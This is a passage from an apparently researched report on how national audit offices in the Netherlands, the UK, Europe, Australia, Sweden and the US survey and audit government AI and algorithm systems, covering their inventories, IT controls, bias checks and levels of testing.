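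About two-thirds of the 433 systems had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. The largest category, with 124 systems, was processing knowledge, such as searching internal documents or turning speech into text. Inspection and enforcement came next with 82, including risk models that predict which people or companies officials should check. Of the 73 generative AI systems, eight were in use and 48 were experiments, so the number in use has probably grown since.

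Organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%) met expectations. According to the English summary, they had sometimes not set goals in advance. An organisation that doesn't know whether its system meets expectations can't tell an auditor much about value for money, even if its paperwork is good. Organisations were more positive about systems they had given up, and judged that 82 of the 141 had performed as expected or better. Some of these had ended because nobody had capacity to develop them further.

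The court also asked whether the organisations had weighed the risks of the 287 systems they were using or trying out. They said they had done so for 132 (46%), had not for 81 (28%), and did not know for 74 (26%). The court's summary that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems therefore counts "don't know" as "no". Several organisations gave understandable reasons, saying that a trial was too recent to assess or that the system used only public information. But organisations had also not assessed the risks of a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk.

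A "yes" could refer to any of the 24 instruments the organisations named, which ranged from the court's own audit framework to a quick scan or a business case. The most common was a data protection impact assessment, which analyses risks to people's personal data but does not establish whether a model is accurate. The court did not examine the content of any of the assessments.

### Coverage of the Dutch algorithm register

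The Dutch government has a public register in which its bodies describe the algorithms they use. In 2024, it included only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%. The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that public sources gave a limited picture of the government's use of AI.

The 5% figure is a harsh measure of the register because the 433 include experiments and abandoned systems. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18% of the 120 in use. This is still low, but it is a better measure of what a citizen would want to know.

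Organisations did not have to register every system. National policy gave them until the end of 2025 to publish all AI systems with a significant impact, and the court expected the AI Act to require registration of high-risk systems in use from 2026. A fair test of the register today would therefore count how many of the systems that organisations should have published are in it. The auditor would need a list of high-impact systems from a source other than the register. The 30 systems that organisations classified as high-risk in the 2024 count are a starting point.

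The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out how public bodies should publish information about their algorithmic tools. In February 2024 the government announced that it would make the standard mandatory for all departments, but in March few public bodies were using it. Romania plans a public catalogue of AI applications in its administration.

### The UK survey of autumn 2023

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports a survey of 89 bodies, 87 of which responded between October and December 2023. The office surveyed most ministerial departments, all non-ministerial departments and 52 of the larger arm's-length bodies, which carry out public work at some distance from ministers. Those 52 accounted for about 98% of arm's-length bodies' operating spending. The survey excluded the National Health Service, local authorities and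 schools, so it missed many of the bodies that deal directly with the public.

The office defined AI as computer systems that use some form of machine learning. It excluded simple rule-based automation, employees' casual use of public AI tools, and AI that comes as a standard part of other software, such as spam filters.

Of the 87 bodies, 32 (37%) had deployed AI and reported 74 use cases in total, typically one or two each. Another 32 were piloting or planning AI but had not deployed any, and the remaining 23 had no plans yet. In all, 61 bodies were piloting or planning AI, including some that had already deployed it, with a median of four projects each. Between 35 and 45 were piloting or planning generative AI.

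The most common purpose of deployed AI was to support operational decisions, such as whom to prioritise or where to enforce rules. For pilots and plans, it was to improve internal processes. Only six of the 32 bodies used deployed AI to provide a service directly to the public. One was HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, whose digital assistant passed customers to an adviser if it could not help.

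Governance lagged behind, with only 21% of the 87 bodies having an AI strategy and 61% planning to write one. About 30% had risk and quality assurance processes that explicitly included AI risks, and 46% planned to introduce them. These figures are now three years old, so they are a useful baseline from when departments were starting to take up generative AI but a poor guide to what departments run today.

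The UK's 37% and the Dutch figure of 40 organisations out of 69, or 58%, do not show that the Netherlands was ahead. The Dutch survey came a year later, the court picked organisations for their impact, and it accepted types of software that the UK office had ruled out.

### The EUROSAI parallel audit

The most recent international comparison is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European association of SAIs. In a parallel audit, each institution gathers evidence in its own country under its own powers, and the group then compares the findings. Israel's State Comptroller led the audit, and the institutions of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part. Norway was not a member of the group, but Carolin Prabhu of its audit office presented the Norwegian audit of AI in central government at the December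 2024 meeting.

The work ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The institutions chose nine topics by vote, and the organisers turned them into more than 92 questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, and others required numbers or an explanation. The group uploaded its first findings in December 2024 and received the last in October 2025. At least one of the national reports behind the audit dates from April 2023, before this work began.

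This audit assessed each country's preparedness, usually by whether its government had a strategy, a budget or a rule. The table gives one main result from each topic. The numbers of countries are calculated from EUROSAI's percentages and the number of responses.

| Topic | What the audit institutions looked for | Countries that had it |
|---|---|---|
| National strategic plan | An approved strategy specifically for AI | 6 of 12 |
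| Budgets | A clearly defined AI budget | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Regulatory guidelines | Published AI guidelines | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Infrastructure | National initiatives to develop AI infrastructure | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Information security | Mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for staff on AI projects | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Digital maturity | A formal government data strategy | 5 of 10 (50%) |
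| Government projects | Ways to monitor and evaluate AI projects | probably 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Human capital | A shortage of AI experts in industry | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Natural language processing | Work on models for the national language | 7 of 9 (78%) |

The broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage, because with so few answers one country moves a percentage by about ten points. The percentages also depend on how the organisers classify countries. EUROSAI's chart puts 58% of countries under dedicated AI strategies, but this includes Albania, which was still drafting its strategy. Some percentages also don't match the responses beside them. For example, EUROSAI reports that 60% of governments direct staff to AI training, but 60% can't result from nine answers.

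Most of the countries without a clear AI budget paid for AI out of general funds for digital projects, spread over several ministries. Auditors there can't easily total the government's AI spending, let alone judge whether the money was well spent. Only five institutions could supply a breakdown, and they used different categories. Computing capacity often took the largest share, and one country put 49% into high-performance computing.

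All the countries that answered had a body responsible for overseeing AI regulation, but only half had published AI guidelines. Six of eight countries had guidelines on ethical concerns such as discrimination and privacy, but only two of nine required developers of AI for public use to check for bias before deployment. Four of the twelve countries (Albania, Israel, North Macedonia and Switzerland) are outside the EU, so not all of them can count on the AI Act to make up for missing national guidelines or requirements.

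**Monitoring.** Seven of nine institutions reported productivity gains from AI in government, but only 44% of countries had mechanisms to assess the impact of AI projects. Unless the two questions went to very different countries, some governments were reporting gains they had no regular way to measure. The most common indicators, used in five of six countries, were productivity, workload and use of resources. Only two of the six tracked accuracy, such as error rates or false positives.

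The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) reaches a much less positive conclusion from the same audit, reporting that AI systems in the countries covered have not yet delivered significant benefits in service quality, speed of decisions or cost. Both accounts could be correct if ministries have saved time on particular tasks without improving the service as a whole. There has been too little evaluation to settle the matter from these data, but the Estonian reading seems safer.

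Every country reported a lack of AI experts, but the question concerned experts in industry, so the finding is weaker evidence about government. Seven of nine also reported a shortage of researchers in universities. A question about barriers to AI in the public sector provides better evidence, with 92% of countries citing a lack of people and digital skills. To close the gap, 78% of respondents mentioned training, but only a third mentioned recruiting specialists or improving their employment conditions.

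**Security.** Only six institutions answered the question about cybersecurity incidents in government AI projects over the past year. Five reported none. The sixth reported a weakness in a chat system that could have put it out of service, and an attempted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text given to a language model. The system had not been deployed. Few of these countries have mandatory security protocols, so the five reports of no incidents may mean that none occurred or that nobody was able to detect them.

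The organisers also asked how many ministries had introduced AI, how many projects had undergone a formal assessment of ethical risks, and what an average project cost. The answers would have produced something like an inventory, but the chapters give no totals for these questions. Half of the ten countries that answered had never carried out a national survey of AI use across government, so their auditors probably had no figures to pass on. The institutions could find out whether a country had a strategy much more easily than what AI its ministries were using.

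### What counts as AI

Much of the variation between surveys comes from differences in what they include. For example, a ministry might have a decision tree for grants, a fraud model trained once on old cases, antivirus software with a learned component, and a pilot that ended last year. Three of the counts would have treated these as follows.

| System | Netherlands 2021 | Netherlands 2024 | UK 2023 |
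|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with rules written by officials | Included if its impact was substantial | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fraud model trained on past cases | Included | Included | Included |
| Antivirus software with a learned component | Excluded, because it has little impact on decisions | Included if the organisation reported it | Excluded if it came as standard |
| Pilot that ended last year | Excluded, because it was not in use | Included | Body counted as piloting, but not among the 74 use cases |

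A ministry with all four would report two, three or one in the three surveys, without having changed anything.

The broad definition of 2021 is better for protecting citizens, because handwritten rules can do as much damage as learned ones. A mistake in a benefit formula, for example, affects everyone who falls under it. But the definition includes so much software that ministries have to guess what the auditor wants. The AI Act's definition is more practical for compliance audits because it matches the legal duties that organisations now have. The UK office excluded embedded tools, which avoided many trivial answers but missed AI built into ordinary office software.

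Estonia's audit office used a narrower definition of AI. In its overview for the parallel audit, which EUROSAI reprints, the office describes the capacity to learn as the key feature of an AI solution. It considers a system with fixed inputs and outputs that can't adapt the way it works to be merely automation. The AI Act says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. On a strict reading of the Estonian test, a fraud model that learned from past cases but stays unchanged afterwards would not count as AI, though such models worry citizens. The office does not seem to have applied its test so strictly, since its examples include the tax authority's fraud detection models.

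### What self-reporting leaves out

Even with a perfect definition, an organisation can report only the uses it knows about. In the UK, 15 of the 32 bodies with deployed AI always or usually identified use cases at the level of the whole organisation before deployment. The National Audit Office suggested that the chief digital and information officer or someone similar fill in the survey, but left the choice to each body. If a local team had bought a tool without telling headquarters, the person answering may not have known about it. The count of 74 use cases is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least under the office's definition.

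Purchased software makes this worse. Of the 287 current Dutch systems, organisations had built 115 entirely in-house and bought 83. One organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that IT systems increasingly contain a substantial AI component, so there was a real chance of acquiring AI unknowingly. A few organisations were not sure whether they were using a system that the AI Act prohibits. They reported two such systems in all, neither in use.

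Organisations may also have reasons to shade their answers. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must meet strict requirements, a limited-risk system has to meet only transparency duties, and a minimal-risk system has no further duties under that law. The Dutch organisations classified their own 287 systems as follows:

- 155 as minimal risk
- 60 as limited risk
- 30 as high risk
- 42 as unknown

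The court warned that the rules create an incentive to choose a lower risk class. This concern applies most to systems built in-house, because the developer is generally responsible for the classification and is also the user. Organisations classified 17 of their 115 in-house systems as high-risk.

This argument is about organisations' motives, and the Netherlands Court of Audit did not reclassify any systems to see whether those motives had affected the labels. The low labels may well be right in most cases, since two-thirds of all the reported systems had no direct effect on the public. Organisations also have a reason to avoid labelling risks too low, because a regulator can impose sanctions for classifying a high-risk system wrongly. But nobody outside the organisations had checked the labels. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, said that "a form of oversight and control is needed"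 so that parliament and government can trust the safeguards for higher-risk AI.

An auditor could check the labels by taking a small sample of 20 systems labelled minimal risk, reading what each one does and who is affected, and classifying them again without seeing the organisation's answer. If the two sets of labels mostly agreed, parliament would have a reason to trust the labels on the other 135. The 42 systems with no class also deserve attention, because an organisation that can't classify a system doesn't know which rules apply to it.

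The UK office reported similar limits to its own work. It did not independently verify the survey answers, and its four case studies did not include audits of individual AI systems. An auditor has to inspect systems one at a time to get that kind of evidence.

### Checking an inventory

Estonia's audit office compared an official list of AI solutions with the results of its own survey. The list, compiled by the ministry in charge of AI policy, included more than 130 solutions in the Estonian public sector or made in cooperation with it. The office sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries and other large organisations, and 48 replied. Twenty of them had created AI solutions, and fewer than 30 solutions were in active use.

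The gap arose partly because the ministry had not updated its list for two to three years at the time of the audit, so the list missed recent systems and still contained some that organisations had stopped using. It also mixed one-off projects with working systems. Specialists interviewed by the office doubted that several of the entries were AI, mainly because the systems could not learn. The office acknowledged that such a system might still suit the organisation and simplify its work.

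The comparison does not prove that 100 entries were wrong, because ten of the organisations never replied, the list covered some organisations that the office had not approached, and it included unfinished projects. To find the errors, an auditor would have to match the entries one by one, asking the named owner of each whether the system exists, whether people use it and what it does. Still, the difference was large enough to show that the ministry could not use its list as intended, to help organisations share experience and avoid building the same thing twice.

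The Estonian list included too much and the Dutch register too little, so an auditor should check an inventory in both directions. Looking for each listed system uncovers entries that are out of date or not AI. Examining the organisation's contracts and software and interviewing its staff uncovers systems that nobody registered. Financial auditors check warehouse stock the same way, by looking on the shelves for items picked from the records and in the records for items picked from the shelves.

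The US Government Accountability Office has checked inventories on a larger scale, because federal agencies have to publish lists of their AI use cases. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of those agencies gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries with no indication of whether a system was planned or in operation. Two included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

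In July 2025 the office compared the 2023 and 2024 inventories of 11 selected agencies. Their reported AI uses had risen from 571 to 1,110, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. Fuller reporting may explain part of the overall rise, since the office had recommended after its first check that agencies correct their lists, but it less easily explains the ninefold rise in generative AI uses.

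## Audits of documents, responsibilities and IT controls

An auditor can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but has to examine the system individually to find out whether anyone is in charge of it. Most published audits of government algorithms are examinations of this kind. Auditors read the documents, interview the people responsible and check the safeguards around the software, but they seldom run the software themselves.

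### How an auditor inspects one system

An annex to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report on the court's audit of nine algorithms, describes the method. The auditors took the risks in the court's framework one at a time and asked each organisation how it had limited them. The organisation had to support its answers with documents. The auditors also held interviews and considered what they observed during them.

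The auditors then rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. A control is a measure that limits a risk, such as a rule that a second person must approve any change to the code. The organisation saw the ratings and could object or send more documents, and the auditors then rated the controls again. At least two auditors made each assessment, and the whole team then reviewed the results for all nine.

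The auditors then rated the remaining risk. If a control was ineffective, they rated the risk high unless the circumstances or another safeguard justified a lower rating. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one of the main elements, such as access rights. This is stricter than the Norwegian method of averaging the scores for each principle.

For a system that decides pension applications, an auditor who follows the framework would ask for documents such as these:

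- design papers that give the system's purpose and the reasons for the main choices
- the contract or service agreement with any supplier
- the data protection impact assessment
- a list of the people who can change the code, and the log of the changes they made

Auditors can check some of these against each other. Suppose the list of people who can change the code includes someone who left the agency in March. If their account still works in June, the agency isn't always withdrawing access rights when people leave, even if its written policy requires it to. The log would show whether anyone had used the account since then.

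If the agency can't produce the list, the auditor can't make the comparison and normally reports a high risk. The finding is that the agency wouldn't know if an outsider had got in, not that one did. This is hard on an agency with careful staff and poor filing, which gets the same rating as a careless one. But if auditors gave agencies the benefit of the doubt, an agency could pass by handing over nothing. Organisations could also satisfy the court by showing that they had knowingly accepted a risk.

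### The Dutch trial on three systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit first used its framework on real systems for its 2021 report. It audited a decision tree for checking applications, an object detector and a facial recognition system for entry, all of which were in daily use and had a substantial impact on citizens or businesses. Because the purpose was to improve the framework, the court gave no verdicts on individual systems and reported most findings without saying which system they concerned.

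The weakest results were for IT general controls. Two of the three owners had little or no information on whether their systems met the standards, and could not supply it or could not do so at short notice. The third produced the documents after the court explained further what it wanted.

A shared service organisation, a public body that provides IT services to other parts of government, managed one of the three systems, and an external company managed another. The ministry that ran the third algorithm itself could provide documents on every part of the framework. Three cases are too few to establish that outsourcing caused the gap in documentation, but the court's wider survey of ministries also supported that explanation.

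The officials who used the outsourced systems assumed that the supplier had proper controls. When the auditors asked for proof, the officials referred them to the supplier. In the case of the shared service organisation, officials cited security guidelines that applied at a higher level of government, but couldn't explain what those guidelines meant for this algorithm. The minister remained responsible but had no information about the quality of the algorithm.

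As a modest remedy, the court recommended that ministries ask whoever manages an algorithm for a formal statement, such as an IT auditor's report, that the controls are adequate. A ministry can do this without understanding the supplier's servers, but it does need to read the report.

The owners did better on privacy. All three systems more or less met the court's requirements, probably because data protection law already obliged organisations to keep the relevant records. One owner had gone further and explained the legislation behind its algorithm in a list of frequently asked questions and a video clip. The court still thought citizens had no easy way to find out which data the government used about them, or where to object.

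The documents and interviews also showed that programmers, data specialists and privacy experts were often involved in building the systems, but lawyers and policy advisers tended to be left out. Organisations put far more effort into design than maintenance, so an algorithm that was lawful at launch could stop complying when the law changed.

One agency designed its system to flag a problem with a person's application without giving a reason, so that staff would investigate for themselves instead of accepting the computer's explanation. An auditor using a checklist that favours explainability would mark the agency down for this, although the aim was to protect applicants from automatic decisions. The court accepted that explanations can influence decision-makers too much, and concluded that auditors need to consider the context.

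### How the court chose the nine algorithms

For the 2022 audit, the court started from the list it had compiled a year earlier. It added suggestions from its teams that audit the ministries every year, an inventory by the research organisation TNO, work by the national ombudsman and the human rights institute, and press reports. It then selected algorithms from these sources, mainly by impact and risk.

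The Netherlands Court of Audit dropped two of the algorithms it first chose because they were no longer in use when the audit began. One was a risk model that the tax authority's Benefits department used from April 2013 to July 2020 to pick out applications for manual checks. The department, which was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, stopped using the model because it did not comply with data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory.

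Auditing only systems in use makes sense if the auditor wants to recommend improvements, but it excluded the system with the worst known record. The nine results therefore probably understate the harm Dutch algorithms had caused people in the preceding decade.

The other dropped system was a pilot at the Social Insurance Bank, which administers state pensions and other benefits. In 2019 the pilot warned municipalities of possible misuse of personal care budgets. Its results were promising, but the health minister stopped it because a national version needed a change in the law. The court used both cases to argue that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks too. The Benefits department could no longer direct its staff to the riskiest applications and needed more people to do checks, while the bodies that granted care budgets lost a source of warnings.

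### The results for each system

Each of the nine systems belonged to a different organisation. "Partly automatic" in the table means that the software could approve a straightforward application by itself, and an official looked at the rest. In the other systems, the software only supplied information to staff.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Role | Result | Main reasons |
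|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Partly automatic | Passed | Sound IT controls |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Data exchange | Support | Passed | Sound IT controls; service agreement with the vehicle registry |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Data exchange | Support | Passed | Sound IT controls; public information on how it processes data |
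| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for Covid-19 business support | Risk model | Partly automatic | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Decision tree | Partly automatic | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Decision tree | Partly automatic | Failed | Weak IT controls |
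| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for people already registered in the Netherlands | Search function | Support | Failed | Supplier-managed without recorded agreements; no adequate proof of IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Support | Failed | Supplier-managed; variables unknown to the owner; no data protection impact assessment |
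| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Learning model | Support | Failed | No check for bias; no privacy assessment; more data than needed |

The six organisations that failed did not know whether only the right staff could access the algorithm and its data, or change the algorithm. The three that passed had access, changes and back-ups under control. IT controls were the main problem at the Enterprise Agency, the Benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank, so half the failures came mainly from weaknesses that an auditor might also find in a payroll system. The court noted that it had reported poor IT management in central government for years.

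These weaknesses are still serious for people who depend on the decisions. If too many employees at the Social Insurance Bank can edit the pension software, one of them could, by mistake or on purpose, change who receives a pension. Without a proper log, the bank might never find out who did it or which applicants were affected. The Netherlands Court of Audit also warned that unauthorised access could lead to corrupted or lost data. When the court asked how organisations protected a particular algorithm and its data, they often cited only general security measures.

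Six of the nine algorithms failed the audit, but an algorithm could fail without a single known wrong decision. The court's summary chart used the same colour for medium and high remaining risk, so readers can't always tell a moderate weakness from a severe one. Several of the organisations disputed the court's conclusions, and the court replied that its criteria came from existing standards and laws.

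The Directorate-General for Migration and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms. Neither had recorded arrangements for governing them or knew whether the supplier was controlling the risks. The migration system was technically simple, since it searched existing records for a person, but the directorate still couldn't show how the supplier managed it.

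The passport-photo system was worse. The office that owned it could not verify its results and did not know which characteristics of a photograph the software used. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. If the software rejected photographs of people of a certain nationality more often, the office might find out only from complaints.

Agencies that depended on an outside body did not always fail. The Central Judicial Collection Agency gets names and addresses for traffic fines from the vehicle registry. It passed because it had a written agreement with the registry on the quality of the service, and because availability, performance and disruptions were regularly monitored.

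**Crime forecasting.** The police used the Crime Anticipation System to forecast, from historical data, where and when the risk of incidents was high. If officers had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily in the past, they would have recorded more offences there, and the system could send them back to the same streets. The police did not check for this, so the court could not rule out bias, but it did not establish that the forecasts were biased.

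The police were also the only one of the nine to collect more personal data than the purpose required. They gathered information on nationality but did not use it in the calculations. An assessment of the privacy risks might have led someone to ask why they were collecting it, but the police had not done one.

Some systems need nationality or related data to work out what a person is entitled to, so an auditor can't fail a system just for using it. The Social Insurance Bank bases the size of a pension on how many years a person lived or worked in the Netherlands. The Benefits department must check that an applicant for housing benefit lives in the country and has Dutch nationality or a residence permit. Six of the other organisations used no such variables, and the passport office could not tell whether it did.

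### Automated decisions in Sweden

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), which predates the Dutch framework, covers automated decisions on parental benefit at the Social Insurance Agency, income tax for private individuals at the Tax Agency, and learner's permits at the Transport Agency. None of the agencies used AI for these decisions. The audit is useful here because software of this kind makes decisions on the largest scale.

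The thirteen agencies that answered the office's survey made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated. The three audited agencies accounted for 80% of the automated decisions. Some of this automation dates from the 1970s, long before audit frameworks for algorithms existed.

The office was mostly positive about efficiency. People got decisions faster, and administrative costs fell for all three services, although the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. The agencies had not always checked whether automation had the effects they wanted, and their records of the checks they did make had shortcomings.

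The three agencies worked systematically to make sure their IT systems worked correctly, and had built automatic checks into both the online services and the systems behind them. But they manually checked too few cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and did only limited monitoring of fully automated decisions, so they lacked a good enough basis for detecting and correcting wrong decisions.

Even if only one in a thousand of the 121 million fully automated decisions were wrong, there would be 121,000 wrong decisions in a year. Such errors could occur even if the system worked exactly as its programmers intended, because they might have misread the law. The agencies themselves identified translating legislation into code as a critical step.

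The auditors also found that responsibility was unclear in places and that some automated decisions lacked clear, readable documentation. They recommended that the Tax Agency clarify who was responsible for its automated decisions, and that all three agencies follow up on whether such decisions were correct. The auditors did not treat automation itself as the risk, and they advised the Transport Agency to consider automating more of its work on learner's permits. Automatic checks had made treatment somewhat more equal, since every case went through the same ones.

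### AI at the Australian Taxation Office

The most detailed audit of one agency's files is the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). In May 2024, the tax office had 43 of its own AI models in production. These models supported decisions, but none made fully automated ones. The auditors looked closely at 14 models deployed since July 2023 and at a separate group that assessed claims for work-related expenses.

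A team of ten carried out the audit at a cost of about A$893,000. They read emails and other records, met officials, and had staff walk them through the systems. They also analysed selected models and considered contributions from the public. They concluded that, overall, the tax office's arrangements were "partly effective".

The Australian National Audit Office said at the front of its report that 32 of the tax office's 43 models in production (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment, an internal check on matters such as privacy and fairness. This overstates the rule-breaking, because the assessments had been compulsory only since January 2022, and only for new or significantly changed work. Twenty-two of the models were new, and 12 of those had no assessment. The tax office counted two older models as significantly changed, and neither had been assessed. By its count, 14 of 24 models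 (58%) lacked a compulsory assessment. The auditors thought its definition of a significant change was too narrow, so the true figure may lie between 58% and 74%.

The tax office fell behind on assessing its expense models. It had included them in a pilot of a supplementary check, the model ethics assessment. The data ethics team asked the data scientists, who worked in the same division, for updates on this assessment in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and got no reply. The tax office completed the separate data ethics assessment in December 2024, more than three years after introducing the first of the models, and expected to complete the model ethics assessment in early 2025.

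The auditors also compared documents with each other. The business requirements for the 14 models were in 33 papers. The tax office could show approval for only 18 of these, yet its staff had signed quality checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted". Auditors could not have found this discrepancy from the checklists alone. The tax office explained that updates to the papers might be recorded elsewhere, and acknowledged that it needed to manage information better.

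**Security.** The tax office's data scientists had worked since December 2022 on a cloud platform that could connect to sensitive data. Officials authorised its use on the understanding that staff would confirm that the security controls worked. The tax office had not finished these checks when it began using the platform, and by June 2024 it had neither completed nor planned the rest. The cloud provider sent regular reports on its own controls, the sort of assurance that the Dutch court had recommended ministries obtain from suppliers, but nobody at the tax office reviewed them for two years.

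The auditors found cases where officials reviewed their own changes to a model's code. For two of the 14 models, the tax office had not separated the people who built the software from those who put it into operation. An ordinary IT auditor would look for the same weaknesses in an accounting system. The consequences are harder to spot in a machine learning model, because a small change may alter which taxpayers the model selects without causing an error message.

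The business side had approved all 14 models before deployment, and signed memos confirmed that 12 of them ran successfully from end to end. But the tax office had set no technical benchmarks that a model had to meet first, and it had less evidence that the models were accurate enough. It also could not provide evidence that it had assessed the 14 models for bias during development or monitored their performance afterwards, although all of them had been in production for less than a year.

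In her foreword, the office's head, Caralee McLiesh, described assurance about governance as a first step. She said the office would continue this work while it developed the skills for more technical audits that "test more deeply how AI tools operate in practice".

### Whether a controlled system makes correct decisions

These audits give good evidence about whether owners control their systems. An owner who can produce an up-to-date list of access rights, a contract that covers the algorithm and a log of changes can notice a fault and trace its cause. But these documents do not show that the decisions are right. If the official who wrote the rules for a decision tree made a mistake, the tree can wrongly refuse thousands of eligible people even when it is perfectly managed and its access log shows no tampering.

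A system can also fail an audit while producing correct results. The Social Insurance Bank failed the Dutch audit mainly because of its IT controls, but its software may well have calculated nearly every pension correctly. The audit result does not show that citizens received the wrong amount.

The Dutch auditors came closest to examining outcomes with the Enterprise Agency's algorithm, which they studied in more depth than the others. The agency paid support to businesses that lost turnover because of Covid-19 restrictions. Its algorithm compared each application with other information the government held, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. It never rejected an application by itself, but sent high-risk ones to an official with a note on what to look at, such as contradictory figures.

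On paper, this is a sensible design because it keeps a human involved in every refusal. The agency used its experience to improve later versions of the algorithm, but it had not analysed the differences between what applicants asked for and what it granted. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that it was therefore unclear whether the agency had been right to approve or reject the applications. The automatic approvals are the larger worry for public money, because no official saw them before payment.

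The court found a simpler version of the same gap elsewhere. Organisations did not always compare what went into an algorithm with what came out, which they need to do to make sure that a large process has not dropped anyone by accident. If 100,000 applications go in and 99,950 results come out, 50 people will not get an answer. Organisations often relied on error messages instead, and assumed that the algorithm had worked properly if there were none.

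Some figures about outcomes can also mislead. The Australian tax office reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60% for two of its expense models. The strike rate is the share of closed cases in which an official adjusted at least one claim after review. It leaves out everyone whose incorrect claims the models did not flag, and it depends on the officials' adjustments being right, so it does not measure the models' overall accuracy. The tax office had measured the old method's performance before it introduced the models in August 2021, but its regular reporting did not compare the models with that baseline. Earlier tests on data from 2015 to 2020 had shown a 19-percentage-point improvement in selecting non-compliant cases, but Parliament would need the same comparison for live cases to know how much the models had improved selection.

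### The claim that algorithms are not black boxes

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that it had been able to examine and assess all the algorithms it identified, and that algorithms were not a black box for it as an independent auditor. A black box is a system where people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how one leads to the other. The court wanted to calm fears that the government had lost control of its own decisions. It also argued that an algorithm can be easier to check than an official, because its instructions are written down and an official's reasoning often isn't.

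Few of the 86 algorithms that ministries had reported to the court used sophisticated techniques, and many of the others were decision trees or similar tools whose rules an auditor can read in full. None was fully self-learning. The court gave this as one reason why the three systems in its trial were relatively easy to explain.

The claim was still too broad. The court had tried its framework on only three of the 86 algorithms, and it couldn't check the input data for one of them because the organisation hadn't kept the data. Outside bodies managed two of the three systems, and the owners of those two couldn't prove that the IT controls were adequate. An auditor who can follow how a model works also needs its input data and evidence that the IT controls are adequate.

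A year later the court wrote, more cautiously, that algorithms were "often" not a black box for auditors. It had seen the models and could explain in outline how they worked. The passport-photo system had become a black box for its owner, which the court blamed on the outsourcing and the vague contract, not the complexity of image recognition. A ministry can fix that problem with a better contract, but a deep-learning model's predictions are hard to analyse even with full access. The court had acknowledged in 2021 that an assessor of such a model can't see which features of the data are weighted more heavily.

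The nine algorithms were a weak test of the claim. Only the passport-photo and police systems were technically complex. Both failed, and neither made decisions on its own. The four that could approve applications automatically all used simple techniques. So the Dutch court had not yet audited a system that was both complex and able to decide a citizen's case alone. An auditor of such a system could still check its contracts, access rights and change log, but would have to study its results to find out how it treated people.

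## Tests of data, accuracy and bias

Auditors can study a model's results at four levels, which differ in how much they take on trust.

### Four levels of testing

| Level | Access the auditor needs | Skill the auditor needs | A fault it could uncover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's results | Test reports and the figures behind them | Basic statistics | The developers never compared groups |
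| Rerunning the developer's code on its data | Code, stored data and the same software versions | Programming | The reported accuracy came from a slip in the calculation |
| Running new tests on fresh or altered cases | A working copy of the model, or its code | Data science, and people who can establish the true answers | The model does worse on this year's claims |
| Posing as a user | Only what the public has | Knowledge of the right answers | The service gives people wrong advice |

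Reading the developers' test results takes little work, but it limits the auditor to what the developers chose to measure. If they did not break the results down by nationality, the auditor cannot use them to compare nationalities.

Auditors can rerun an algorithm on the agency's data to check the developers' calculations. They call this reperformance, and financial auditors do it whenever they recalculate a total. It uncovers coding errors and undocumented steps, but not bad data, because the auditor uses the same data and gets the same misleading answer. It is also impossible if the agency hasn't kept the data, as was the case with one system in the Dutch trial of 2021.

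An auditor can run a new test on cases that arrived after the developers finished training the model, to see how well it performs on people it was not trained on. This is expensive because someone has to establish the truth about each case. For a fraud model, that means investigating every case in the sample, including those that look innocent.

It takes less work to copy a real claim, change one detail and see whether the model's output changes, as in the counterfactual approach to fairness that Riksrevisjonen considered. This only works for details that the model receives, so the auditor can't use it to look for bias against disabled people in a model that has no field for disability. Beckstrom suggests that the auditor also train and test other models and compare them with the one the agency chose. If a simple decision tree did nearly as well, the agency would have to explain why it needed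 a model that people can't interpret.

Posing as a user requires the least access of any test, and it checks the whole service instead of the model alone. It works well for chatbots, phone lines and online calculators, but poorly for fraud models, because auditors would have to invent claimants and submit false claims.

Audit institutions have mostly examined results rather than rerun code. The UK National Audit Office's work on a benefits model relies on the benefits department's own figures. Canada's Auditor General has posed as a member of the public. Dutch inspectors ran a new test on the probation service's risk formulas, but they don't work for an audit institution. Rerunning a developer's code appears mainly as advice. Beckstrom explains what records an auditor would need to do this but gives no example of one doing it.

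### A made-up fraud model

Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit applications for fraud checks, and investigators later establish the truth about all 10,000 applicants.

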